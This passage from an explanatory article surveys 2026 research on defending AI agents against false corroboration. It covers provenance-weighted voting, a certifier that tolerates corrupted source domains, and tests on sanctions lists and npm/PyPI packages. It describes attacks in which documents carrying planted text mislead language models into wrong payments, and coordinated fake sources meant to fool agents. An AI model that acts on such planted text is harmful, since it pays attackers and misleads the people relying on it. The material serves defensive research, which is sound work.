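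The model with the most errors still accepted 22 of 30 weakly sourced claims after the researchers gave it a full map of the citations. It accepted none when they told it what to conclude from the map. Such a conclusion can easily get lost between steps of a system. GPT-4o correctly identified 97 of 100 weak cases when asked directly, but when the next step received only its written summary, 76 of the 100 answers described the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary cut that number to 3. A system that counts a claim's original sources should therefore pass the result along as a separate field rather than rely on prose.

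### Giving related sources one vote

A formula that combines several sources can also use their provenance. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for robots that hand objects to people. In the paper's simulation, three channels supply evidence about what the robot should do: the person's instructions, the geometry of the scene and the risk along the robot's path. The method groups the geometry and risk channels because both come from the same description of the scene.

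For each possible action, a group contributes only as much support as its least supportive member. If the geometry channel gives an action 6 units of support and the risk channel gives it 4, their group contributes 4, not 10. The method then adds the support from the language channel, which forms its own group. Adding a hundred exact copies of the geometry channel's output to its group would not change the total.

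In 2,400 constructed cases, all three channels confidently supported the same wrong action. The method required three separate groups in such cases but found only two, so it requested confirmation every time. With this check switched off, it allowed all 2,400 wrong actions. But the check did not distinguish false agreement from true agreement, because the simulation had only two groups and equally confident agreement on the right action would have triggered the same request.

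AI agents that run on the same language model also tend to make the same mistakes. Berti-Equille, a co-author of the 2009 work on copying between databases, studied 13 agents in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026). On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the six agents that ran on Llama 3.2 answered 43 to 49% of the questions correctly, and the four that ran on Qwen2.5 answered 76 to 83% correctly. A majority vote favoured the larger, weaker group. Making agents on the same model split one vote equally raised accuracy from 62.4% to 71.6% on 160 questions, and from 67.4% to 70.7% on 10,000 questions.

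This discount usually lowers accuracy when the largest group is also the most accurate. Berti-Equille repeated the MMLU test with hundreds of smaller pools of agents. Among randomly chosen pools, one vote per base model lost to a majority vote in 84% of those where the largest group was the most accurate, and beat it in 98% of the others. Neither of the two statistics tested could reliably distinguish these cases without known answers. With 20 known answers, using only the most accurate agent worked better, giving 80.5% accuracy.

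### How many sources would an attacker have to corrupt?

The weights in these methods reduce the effect of false agreement but don't guarantee a correct result. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, give a guarantee for AI agents that take actions such as paying an invoice. Their program, the certifier, lets an action proceed only if the evidence would still identify the right action after an attacker had corrupted a given number of control domains. A control domain is an organisation or system that, if compromised, would let an attacker falsify whatever it issues.

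Let D(i) be the set of control domains that could each, acting alone, remove or falsify record i. If the program knows where the Calder Valves records came from, the sets are:

D(directory entry) = {directory, applicant}

D(news item) = {news site, applicant}

D(review) = {review site, applicant}

The certifier searches for the smallest group of domains that includes at least one member of every set. Here the applicant alone is enough, so the three records count as one. Without information about the applicant's role, each set would contain only a website and the count would be three. Likewise, when a country's sanctions list repeats a United Nations designation, either the country or the UN could remove the entry, so the two listings do not count as separate evidence.

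Suppose that N separate domains supply a value, such as the name of the company to pay, and that an attacker controls at most k of them. The certifier accepts a value if at most k domains disagree with it and no other value meets that condition. It can then find the right value whenever

N > 2k

The corruption radius is the largest k that satisfies this condition, which is (N − 1)/2 rounded down. Three domains can tolerate one corrupted domain, five can tolerate two, and seven can tolerate three.

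With two domains and one attacker, the certifier can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which domain is corrupted, so it abstains and refers the decision to a person. Pandey and colleagues prove that abstaining is unavoidable, because if two different actions each fit the evidence with at most k corrupted domains, any program that picks one will be wrong in one of the two situations. A fact with a single source always has this problem, so the certifier can accept it only with a trusted anchor, a source that the designers assume an attacker cannot corrupt.

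The certifier counts domains rather than roots because one corrupted domain can issue several original records, each with its own root. In a test with two domains, a program that counted roots accepted a false value when the corrupted domain issued two originals. The certifier abstained because it gave each domain only one vote.

The guarantee fails if the attacker controls more than k domains. The three websites in the Calder Valves case have separate owners, but if anyone can post on all three, the applicant effectively controls three domains. A certifier designed to tolerate one corrupted domain would accept the certificate, and one designed to tolerate three would need seven sources. Pandey and colleagues reduce this danger by fixing the list of eligible sources before the agent reads any evidence. A site that publishes whatever companies submit should not be on that list.

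The researchers tested the certifier with five current language models that had to work out a payment from five documents, one of which sometimes contained text meant to mislead the model. Four of the models took the attacker's value from the tampered document when they read it alone. When those four read all five documents together, they proposed a wrong payment in 72 to 100% of attacks. The certifier, which combined separate readings of each document, made no wrong payments. Each attack used only one document, so the test did not cover coordinated false corroboration with live models. In a simulation without models, several corrupted domains gave the same false value, and the certifier never accepted it when there were no more than k of them.

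### How often are there enough sources?

The guarantee is useful only if separate sources exist. Pandey and colleagues counted the sources for 70,966 people, companies and other entities in OpenSanctions, a database that combines official sanctions lists. The table shows how many domains had designated each entity, first with every list treated as separate and then with lists from the same jurisdiction or body merged.

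| Issuing domains | Every list separate | Related lists merged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 62.5% | 74.6% |
| Two or more | 37.5% | 25.4% |
| Three or more | 22.7% | 14.9% |
| Four or more | 14.5% | 11.7% |

At most 14.9% of the entities therefore have enough domains to tolerate a corrupted one. Another 10.5% have exactly two, which is enough to notice a disagreement but not to resolve it. The true shares are probably lower, because governments share information and coordinate their sanctions. But an entity with one issuing domain is not necessarily doubtful, because a government can impose sanctions by itself, and its own list is then the right place to check.

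The researchers' second test concerned software packages, which programmers download from a public registry. An attacker may publish a package that falsely claims to come from a well-known project's repository, the place where its developers keep the code. For 450 packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, the researchers looked for three witnesses to the true repository:

- the repository that the registry lists for the package
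- a digitally signed record of how and from what code the package was built
- a statement in the repository itself that it produces the package

No package had three separate witnesses, although about 16% seemed to. For each of those, GitHub's build service had produced the signed record, and GitHub also hosted the repository. Someone who took over the repository could change its statement and have the build service issue a genuine signed record for malicious code, so the statement and the signed record counted as one witness. About 90% of the well-attested packages had exactly two witnesses, the registry and the repository. On PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, none of the 300 packages had three, although 32% seemed to.

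Two witnesses are still useful. In simulated attacks that changed the registry's entry, the certifier detected the conflict for every package with a second witness and accepted none of the false repositories. A program that relied on the registry alone accepted all of them.

### Missing provenance and hidden connections

An attacker can also withhold provenance. Pandey and colleagues recommend assigning every record of unknown origin to one shared "unknown" domain, so that together they count as one vote. Hiding an origin can then make the certifier abstain, but it can't create an extra vote. But honest websites that keep no provenance also share that single vote.

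False provenance does more damage when it makes related sources look separate than when it makes separate sources look related. In a simulation by Jin and colleagues with provenance corrupted at a rate of 50%, wrongly splitting groups led to a wrong action in 4.9% of all cases, and wrongly merging them in 1.1%. Ignoring provenance led to a wrong action in 8.8%, so even very poor provenance was better than none in this simulation. If a wrong action would be worse than a delay, a designer who is unsure whether two sources are related should usually merge them.

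Patterns of agreement can partly replace missing provenance. Berti-Equille added artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each question in a science test. Accuracy stayed at about 86% when the agents' shared base model was disclosed to the system. When it was concealed, the system could still discount agents that often agreed, and accuracy was about 72%. But this method needs many questions, so, like copy detection in databases, it would miss a single planted claim.

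Even accurate provenance can miss a shared cause of error. If one language model reads every document for the certifier, it might make the same mistake on all of them. In each of six set-ups, Pandey and colleagues checked 654 readings of untampered documents and found no two that agreed on a wrong value, though their test documents were all about payments.

*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a similar problem for agents that act on web pages. Its system checks a page in several ways, including its code and its on-screen appearance. An attacker who controls the page can defeat several of these checks at once, whereas independent checks would seldom all fail together. The system therefore also uses evidence from outside the page, such as the user's instructions and the browser's record of where the page came from.

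### What the safeguards cost

**Trusted registries** can settle claims that have only one source. For Calder Valves, the buyer could ignore all three websites and check the certifying body's register. But somebody has to keep a register up to date, and newcomers may have to wait to be added. In a comparison by Pandey and colleagues, a system that paid only suppliers on an approved list paid none of the legitimate new ones.

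A registry also concentrates trust in one place. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, measured this with four programs that label network traffic as harmless or as a type of attack. When three of the four gave the same false label, a majority vote was always wrong. Zhang then added an independent check that compared the raw traffic with known examples. The check alone was right every time, while a fixed rule that used it to test the programs' labels was right in 80 to 83% of cases and abstained in the rest.

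But the check's reliability depended on the known examples. When Zhang mislabelled 30% of them, the check's accuracy fell to 59%, and the combined system did about as badly even when all four programs were right. Anyone who relies on a registry should therefore test its accuracy and protect it as carefully as the system that depends on it.

**Signed records** are hard to forge in another organisation's name or alter unnoticed. A signature doesn't show that the content is true or that the issuer is independent of the other sources, as the npm packages illustrate. Signatures help only if issuers sign their records and protect their keys, and if software checks the signatures.

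Source history is hard to fake quickly. Half of the 307 repositories that Pandey and colleagues examined were at least 11 years old. But requiring two years of history, endorsements from 50 users and three contributors would have excluded 26% of the 307. They use history only to decide which sources are eligible, because a repository's age does not show that a particular package came from it.

Abstention prevents some wrong decisions but also delays some right ones. When the certifier required all three documents to agree, it refused up to 12% of honest payments, depending on the model. When it had five documents and allowed one to disagree, it refused at most 4%. Under the stricter rule, a competitor could also block an honest supplier by planting a single false denial.

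**Human review** handles the cases that a program refuses, and it takes too much of analysts' time if the program refuses too many. In Zhang's tests, a language model without the independent check refused 63% of the cases where the four programs genuinely disagreed. Zhang estimates that such a model would send analysts about 2,400 easily resolved cases a day. Reviewers also need better evidence than the program had. For Calder Valves, a reviewer could call the certifying body, using a telephone number that doesn't come from any of the three planted pages.
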